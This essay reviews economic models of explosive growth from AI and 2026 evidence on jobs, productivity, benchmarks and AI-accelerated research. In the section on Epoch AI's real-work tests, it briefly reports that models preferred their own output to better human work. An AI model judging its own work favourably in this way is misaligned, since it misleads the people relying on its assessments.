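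Hanson suggests looking for the next phase in a small part of the economy that is already growing at the new rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took around a century to double. AI computing capacity is an obvious candidate today. But Hanson warns that fast-growing activities almost always slow once the size of the whole economy starts to limit them.

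### Kremer and Roodman's continuous acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth had been speeding up all along. Roodman, who worked at Open Philanthropy, built on his model. Both use an equation of the form

growth rate = *s* × *Y*^*B*,

where *Y* is the size of the economy or population and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If *B* is above 0, a bigger economy grows faster. Kremer applied the equation to population and estimated *B* at 1.22. For world output since 10,000 BCE, Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55.

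With *B* at 0.55, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so each doubling takes only 68 per cent as long as the one before. The latest doubling took 19 years, so the next would take about 13 years, then 9, then 6. Infinitely many such doublings would take only about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's central estimate is 2047, which is earlier because his equation, fitted to twelve thousand years of data, implies faster growth than the world has had in recent decades.

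Infinite output is impossible, and an earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended a similar curve for population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were apparently joking about the date, but world population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved.

Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that will eventually matter, such as the limited supply of energy and natural resources. When he changed a related model to include resources that economic activity depletes, output soared and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and could speed up sharply or crash.

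His main improvement on earlier work was to add chance to the equation, so that a plague or an early invention could change the course of later growth. He then ran thousands of simulated histories. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations, which is a good fit for such a simple equation. Shifting every figure to the edge of its margin of error moves the central date only to 2043 or 2050. The total speed-up since 10,000 BCE is large enough to be clear despite errors of this size.

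The equation does much worse on the Industrial Revolution. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820. Actual output was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, and those since 1990 have been surprisingly low. If growth had been speeding up smoothly with some random variation, the surprises should not come in runs like this.

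The equation also works badly for income per person. When Roodman fitted it to that series, the typical simulated economy reached infinity by 6600 BCE. The smooth long-run curve mostly reflects population growth and is a much weaker guide to living standards, which most people have in mind when they compare AI with the Industrial Revolution.

### Garfinkel's one-off step

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reviewed the evidence behind these curves, including archaeological data that he believes economists had not used before. He found almost no evidence that the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution continued an older trend. A single increase in the growth rate over those centuries fits the evidence at least as well.

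His main reason is the poor quality of the data. As far as he could tell, all of Kremer's population figures between 10,000 BCE and 400 BCE come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. The best-grounded data he found were weakly at odds with steady acceleration. He also thinks Kremer's model exaggerates how much of early growth came from innovation.

A reply posted below Garfinkel's summary accepts much of this criticism but not the conclusion. Growth seems to have been faster between 1 CE and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for 1 CE could remove the difference. Discarding the data for those centuries weakens the evidence for steady acceleration without supporting a sudden step. The data since 1500, which are the most reliable, show growth rising over several centuries. A model with three separate phases also has more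 adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation, so it ought to fit the data better even if it is wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about how fast growth accelerated. Garfinkel tests the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of 1. Roodman estimates a *B* of 0.55, which implies a weaker acceleration, so evidence against the claim Garfinkel tests may not refute Roodman's.

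The data are not good enough to settle whether growth sped up smoothly or in steps. They clearly show that growth is far faster now than in 10,000 BCE, and everyone in the debate accepts this. People disagree about the path in between, where the figures are mostly guesses. Roodman's model failed to predict nineteenth-century growth, which favours some kind of step, but growth rose gradually after 1500, so any such step was a long one.

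Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that a step increase in growth could happen twice. He says a future explosion in growth would remain plausible, though his case for it would be somewhat weaker. If Garfinkel is right, the trend is no longer a reason to expect another speed-up, so people who expect one from AI have to explain how AI would cause it.

### How richer economies used to produce more ideas

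The usual explanation for accelerating growth is a feedback loop in which ideas lead to more output, output to more people, and people to more ideas (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). For example, a farmer who invents a better plough can share the design with every other farmer without losing it, and the extra food keeps more people alive to have ideas of their own. In the data Davidson uses, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900.

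The loop broke around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output still paid for more machines and research, but it no longer led to more people. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by a fairly steady 2 per cent a year since about 1900. In Davidson's account, the growing number of researchers has roughly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the number of researchers stops growing, income growth should slow, and he considers stagnation as plausible as explosive growth.

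AI could restore the loop if it did the work of people. Some of the output would be spent on more AI workers, who would produce more ideas and more output. A company can copy a program in minutes, whereas raising and educating a human worker takes about twenty years. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output doubles every two to three years. He thinks growth this fast is plausible by 2100 but far from certain.

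Erdil and Besiroglu reach a similar view in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) after examining nine counterarguments, including regulation and shortages of land and energy. They think AI that could broadly replace human labour might plausibly make growth ten times faster, but that nobody should be highly confident that it will.

### Whether the loop would be strong enough

A loop of this kind speeds up only if doubling everything that goes into it more than doubles output. Let *α* be the share of production that depends on inputs people can build more of when output rises. A widely used estimate, which Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) discusses, implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25 per cent. Doubling those inputs along with research therefore multiplies output by

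2^(*α* + 0.32).

Today, machines and buildings can grow with output but the workforce can't. If the inputs that can grow account for a share *α* of production equal to 0.4, the figure Nicholas Crafts used for Britain, doubling them and the research multiplies output by about 1.65. Because output less than doubles, the next expansion is proportionally smaller and growth slows. If AI workers could do everything that people do, only natural resources would stay fixed. If a tenth of production depends on those resources, *α* is 0.9 and the same doubling multiplies output by 2.3. The extra output then funds a larger expansion next time, and growth speeds up. This happens when *α* is above 0.68.

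The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects that this result depends heavily on the assumptions. The figure of 0.32 was estimated from past research done by humans. If companies put vast numbers of AI researchers to work on the same problems, each extra one might add much less. The study behind the estimate also found that American research productivity was already halving every 13 years. An industry can also run out of demand. A pizzeria may keep getting better at making pizza, but its customers will eventually want hamburgers, and some ideas about pizza won't help with those.

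This is a fair warning about using an old number in a very different economy. But if *α* were 0.9, the return to research would have to fall from 0.32 to below 0.1 before the loop stopped speeding up. The high value of *α* depends on a more vulnerable assumption, that AI workers could do everything people do.

Most economists have not expected anything like this. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it at least 90 per cent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. But the survey included growth rates only for the twentieth century and had no questions about advanced AI, so it is weak evidence about what AI would do.

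### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Huge gains in computing power have not been enough to transform the economy. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, points out that an ordinary desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, and American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent a year (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

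He explains that production, like a chain, depends on its weakest links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed while its far more advanced parts worked. Jones (2026) gives a more everyday example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A computer can solve a large set of equations almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

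Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this into a model of the whole economy. Its central number is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below one, so that every task is essential. With *σ* at 0.5, two equally important groups of tasks combine as a harmonic mean. If machines produce an amount *M* of one group and people produce an amount *H* of the other, total output is

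*Y* = 2*MH* / (*M* + *H*).

When both are 1, output is 1. If machines become twice as productive, output rises to 1.33. It reaches 1.82 when they are ten times as productive and 1.98 at a hundred times. However productive the machines become, output cannot exceed 2, because people still produce the same amount of the other half.

The limit depends on how much of the work people still have to do and whether displaced workers can help with it. Suppose people start out doing all the tasks, and machines then become able to do some of them in unlimited amounts.

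| Share of tasks machines take over | Highest possible output if displaced workers stay idle | Highest possible output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 11 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

*Output starts at 1, and* σ *is 0.5.*

The result depends heavily on whether workers move to other tasks. If machines take over half the tasks and everyone moves to the other half, twice as many people do the remaining work, and output quadruples. But telephone operators and handloom weavers often couldn't make such a move.

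The table also shows how much automation Hassabis's "ten times bigger" would require. If he means that incomes become eleven times as high, machines would have to take over about 70 per cent of tasks if everyone could move, or 91 per cent if nobody could. If he means ten doublings, they would have to take over 97 to 99.9 per cent. These are minimum figures, because real machines are neither free nor unlimited.

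### How much the bottlenecks slow growth down

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on the American economy since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even with much better machines for the tasks already automated.

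The researchers asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they describe as "heroic". Their paper is also marked as preliminary. Its forecasts are best read as illustrations of how bottlenecks work.

If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in their model speeds up but reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes much slower growth from an earlier version, in which output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 and any explosion comes after 2100.

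According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040 in the fastest case, a rate that would double output in less than six years. The blogger expects at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

Jones adds that weak links could make harm come faster than benefits, because a chain fails if any one link breaks. An AI system that was superhuman only at programming might do little for growth, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system.

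### The assumption that decides between the two sides

The two sides agree more than they appear to. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes once machines have taken over the last weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu make their claim only for AI that can broadly replace human labour. Whether growth booms or explodes depends on whether people must still do some essential share of the work, in research as well as in production, and for how long.

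How easily tasks can replace each other matters only while such a share remains. If *σ* were 2 instead of 0.5, machines that were a hundred times as productive at half the tasks would raise output about thirtyfold instead of almost doubling it, and output would have no upper limit. But the evidence favours a low *σ*. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for how easily capital and labour replace each other, and Robert Allen's figure for early industrial Britain was lower.

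The past fifty years of computing therefore support Jones's view as long as AI remains a tool for particular tasks. That history is weaker evidence about a system that could learn each remaining task as it became the bottleneck. No earlier machine could do that, so long-run growth data can't show how soon the last tasks would be automated.

Whether machines can do every task matters even more for workers than for growth, because the bottlenecks that hold back output also keep human work valuable. In the harmonic-mean example, when machines become ten times as productive at their half of the tasks, total output rises by 82 per cent, but the pay of the people doing the other half more than triples because their work is now scarce. People who lost their jobs to the machines benefit only if they can move into that work. If machines could do the other half too, the scarcity that raised pay would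 disappear. Hanson expects that most income would then go to the owners of land, machines and businesses, and that wages could fall too low for most people to live on.

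## What jobs and productivity data show about AI so far

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI has had no visible effect on total employment in the United States and at most a small one on productivity. The clearest change is that Americans in their early twenties are finding it harder to get work in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Over the past year, AI's scores on tests of complete jobs have risen much faster than anything in the economic data.

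### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks a fixed group of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do and divides them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

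Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the difference was much larger. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If exposed jobs had kept pace, 100 of them would have become 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall is

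1 − 89/110 ≈ 19 per cent.

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

This gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. After 2022, workers left their jobs at a lower rate in both exposed and unexposed occupations. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, also found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people there take longer to find new jobs, not because they lose jobs faster. Base pay has hardly moved, so anyone looking only at wages today would miss most of what is happening. Handloom weavers' pay, by contrast, collapsed long before their numbers did.

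Changes in employment also seem to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic sorts requests to its model Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works through it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly hand tasks over. In occupations where users mainly work with the model, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. Higher interest rates or the end of remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

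The main reason for doubt is that occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. In a version of the analysis that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halved to 9 points. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. They reply that AI may harm graduates' job prospects in particular, because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They also found a similar gap between more and less exposed occupations among jobs that don't require a degree.

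Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers therefore describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured AI's effect, so the 19 per cent figure is not an estimate of it. AI is probably part of the explanation, since the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

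### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied actual use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They worked with Denmark's statistics office to survey people in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. In the latest round, in late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded. They linked the answers to official records of each person's earnings and hours up to December 2024.

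One study compared the change in chatbot users' earnings since ChatGPT's release with the change for similar people who didn't use chatbots. If users' pay had risen by 6 per cent and non-users' by 5 per cent, for example, the estimated effect would have been about 1 per cent. The actual estimates for earnings and hours centre on zero, and they are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported saving a lot of time.

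Work had changed more than pay. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, 93 per cent of workers had used one at work and 19 per cent reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the saved time on other parts of their job. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with an initiative of this kind had taken on new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output, compared with 8 per cent elsewhere. These tasks are a small example of the reinstatement effect, in which new work raises demand for labour. However, checking may last only as long as chatbots make mistakes that people can catch.

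Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Earnings for those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings, but they were too few to change the average noticeably. People often change jobs because they found better pay, so AI may explain little of the difference.

Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has declined in Denmark, as in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cut back on young staff any more than other workplaces did. The simplest explanation is that something other than AI caused the decline. AI could still be responsible if employers stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer of them, or if firms that adopted AI took business from firms that didn't. The comparison is also limited because about 40 per cent of workers at workplaces that did not encourage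 chatbots had used them anyway.

The Danish results are strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on users' pay or hours over two years, but much weaker evidence about the effects of AI agents, which have improved greatly since the records ended.

### Occupational change compared with the computer and internet eras

Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale measured how the share of workers in each occupation changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, as they explain in an article for Brookings. They compared the pace of change with the pace when computers and the internet arrived, according to CFO Brew's *AI's changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025).

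The Yale Budget Lab tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 per cent of the workforce and nurses rise from 10 to 12 per cent, the mix has changed by 2 per cent. If AI were replacing clerks on a large scale, the mix should change faster than usual. The lab found that it was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the acceleration began before AI was widely used at work, as Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025) reports. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

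The occupational mix is a crude measure of how AI changes work. A lawyer who leaves half the research to AI is still counted as a lawyer, and a firm that stops hiring trainees barely changes the totals for years. But the comparison rules out the sudden collapse of many occupations in the first three years that some company heads had predicted.

### Why the studies disagree

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), another American study, found no significant rise in new graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. Fairlie and Wu compared it with previous summers, older graduates and young people without a degree. They still found no significant rise when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

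| Study | People | Latest data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Americans aged 22 to 25 | June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Employment 19% short |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danes in 11 exposed occupations | December 2024 | Chatbot users and similar non-users | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Budget Lab at Yale | The whole American workforce | August 2025 | Computer and internet eras | Slightly faster change, which began before AI |
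| Fairlie and Wu | Recent American graduates | August 2026 | Earlier summers, older graduates, young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |

Most of these results can be true together. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 19 per cent shortfall among the young workers in those two groups therefore comes to only about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss.

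Employment in exposed occupations can also fall without raising unemployment. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a restaurant is still employed. Young women who would have become telephone operators took other kinds of work instead. Young Americans have only partly done the same. At the firms in the ADP sample, total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 2 per cent, while employment in every older age group grew.

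The disagreement about cause is harder to resolve because Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell which firms use AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard can't fully measure its effects on firms that don't. According to a review of the research for Brookings, the evidence is inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups are premature. That is a fair judgement about whether AI is responsible, but hiring of young people has fallen, whatever the cause.

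### American productivity and AI's share of it

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate was 3.6 per cent (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). The bureau's initial figure for the previous quarter was only 1.4 per cent. Quarterly growth varies too much to show a trend.

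Productivity data are more informative over longer periods. Productivity rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but almost the same as the average since 1947. Growth has recovered from a weak period, but it does not yet resemble an industrial revolution.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to the level of productivity since 2019 (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI really raised productivity?"). Spread over the roughly three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.14 points a year. Steam added 0.02 points a year to British productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.20 points a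 year between 1830 and 1850. If Furman is right, AI has made in a few years an annual contribution that steam took about seventy years to reach, but one that is still hard to see in national figures.

Other economists also give AI little credit for the recent pickup:

- Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that most of it began before generative AI spread.
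- Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use AI more have grown faster, but this explains little of the total.
- Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Yicai that total factor productivity did not drive growth in 2024 and 2025. Workers produced more for other reasons, such as having more equipment.

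The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, updated in March 2026, he says that revised national figures have begun to show signs of gains from AI. The timing weakens that argument, because the recovery began before AI spread and so must have at least one other cause.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), Soto, Thieu and Allen, also at the Federal Reserve, suggest a better test than the national total: comparing industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed industries, but the differences have stayed fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, they should be widening.

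Large gains in experiments may not add up to much for a firm, because AI may speed up only part of a job. Suppose a programmer spends 30 per cent of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that part. The programmer saves 15 per cent of the week, and the firm gains even less if the new code then has to wait for review.

In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than executives perceived. Furman thinks that perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well, most have not really started, and some are losing productivity while they experiment, as in the early part of the J-curve. If a tenth of the economy became 10 per cent more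 productive and another tenth became 5 per cent less so, national productivity would rise by only 0.5 per cent.

Workers have received little of the recent growth. Real hourly pay rose by 0.7 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while productivity rose by 2.4 per cent. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947. These figures look like a small Engels' pause, but AI can't have been the main cause if it has added as little to output as most of these economists think.

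### Tests of complete jobs

AI's ability to do whole pieces of work has improved much faster than the economic data have changed. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents match or beat professionals on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of the next-best models in Anthropic's results.

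In the same month, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

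The two tests involve different kinds of work. A freelance project usually comes with a brief and ends when the client accepts the result. An employee often has to work out what the brief should be, and Epoch's staff know things about the organisation that are hard to write down. A firm could therefore stop buying some freelance work from people well before it could replace the employee who commissioned it.

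Epoch's results also show how a model can improve without producing usable work. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent on average but never met the staff standard. If a report has to meet ten requirements before a manager can send it out, a model that meets eight every time scores 80 per cent but never produces a usable report. If the next model meets all ten, its score rises by a quarter and every report is usable. Demand for the people who write such reports could therefore fall suddenly, after years in which better models had no effect on it.

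### How quickly expectations can change

Young mathematicians' career expectations have changed faster than any change could appear in employment figures. In October 2026, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so that release can't explain the change.

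The survey measures beliefs, not job losses. Universities had not dismissed the respondents, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to respond. But beliefs can change a profession before employers do. If talented students leave mathematics because they expect no jobs, there will be fewer young mathematicians even if universities would have hired them. The Lancashire crowds who attacked power looms in 1812 also acted partly because they feared losing work later.

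### Which historical pattern the data resemble

The productivity figures look most like those from the early years of steam and electricity. Soto and colleagues call the present a "buildout phase", in which firms invest heavily before the wider gains arrive. The main difference is that AI has reached this stage faster, within a few years.

According to the employment figures, people already working in AI-exposed occupations have mostly kept their jobs, while the next generation is having trouble getting in. This differs from what happened in all four trades that machines replaced. When American cities automated their telephone exchanges, for example, the operators lost their jobs, but the next generation of young women found other work. The pattern with AI is closer to attrition, which spares older workers. If it continues for long, firms will run short of experienced staff unless AI becomes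 able to do their work too.

A slow start like this is consistent with either a slow or a fast transition. The table compares two cases in which AI now adds 0.14 percentage points to yearly productivity growth, as Furman's estimate implies. In one, its contribution rises by 0.05 points each year, and in the other it doubles each year.

| Years from now | Slow path | Fast path | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
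| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.12 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 4.48 | 4.09 |

*Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth.*

After one year, the paths differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is too little to detect because revisions to the official figures can be larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first put growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1 per cent, and the revision raised it to 2.4 per cent. By the third year, the difference would be easy to see. By the fifth, the fast path would bring total growth close to the 7 per cent a year that the mildest reading of Demis Hassabis's claim requires.

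Employment data may give an earlier warning. For workers aged 26 to 30, the employment gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI is only 5 to 7 percentage points, depending on the sample, compared with 18 to 19 points for those aged 22 to 25. If AI begins to replace experienced workers, that gap should widen and spread to older groups, and more people in exposed occupations should lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, but found no increase in their own national sample.

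## Whether AI is speeding up research, and the forecasts that rest on it

The productivity figures for 2026 fit both a slow transition and a fast one. The fast one is much more likely if AI is speeding up research, especially research on AI itself. If AI can help invent its successors, which steam and electricity could not, then the delays of eighty years for steam and forty for electricity are a poor guide to how long AI will take. Demis Hassabis's forecast of a single decade depends on something like this speed-up in research.

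### Proofs of long-open problems

The clearest reported evidence that AI can do original research comes from mathematics. *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网, reports that mathematicians at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers and limits how far the number of primes can stray from a simple formula. The proof reportedly runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

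A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that the models found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version existed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around, and human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

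Both proofs show what AI can do, but two successes are too few to estimate a rate of discovery. They are also weak evidence about whether AI can improve AI, because AI research relies on experiments.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They measure success by the *loss*, also called log-perplexity. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each piece of text that actually comes next, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the right continuation a probability of about 37 per cent on (geometric) average, compared with about 47 per cent at a loss of 0.76.

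In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

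Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss figures for 13 OpenAI models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, lowering the loss from GPT-4's level to 0.76 would take almost seven years. At the new rate it would take one year, and a further fall to 0.70 would take about five months.

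A sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that AI as a whole sped up sevenfold, because loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of training. Much of the progress since 2023 has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes his own company's loss curve.

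The old rate was also unusually low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) explains that OpenAI failed for two years to train larger models successfully, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If that is right, the line is steep because OpenAI is clearing a backlog, and it should flatten when the backlog is gone.

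METR's follow-up found no break in the trend of broad capability indexes to match the break in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use the extra text they produce while working on a problem. Until somebody explains the mismatch, the loss figures are poor evidence of how much faster AI is becoming useful, though they are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining has improved sharply.

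### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff also worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on models, computing and staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

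Outsiders can't check that last figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

Anthropic's faster progress may have come from the introduction of models that reason at length before answering, rather than from AI assistance with research. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed when it introduced such models that year. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents were not good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed a year later, perhaps from the same one-off benefit. Epoch AI likewise found that three of four capability measures sped up when reasoning models arrived.

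If the late arrival of reasoning explains the speedup, the pace of progress would double once and then hold steady, but if AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, progress should keep getting faster. A single year of data, with a confidence interval as wide as METR's, isn't enough to distinguish a one-time increase from continuing acceleration.

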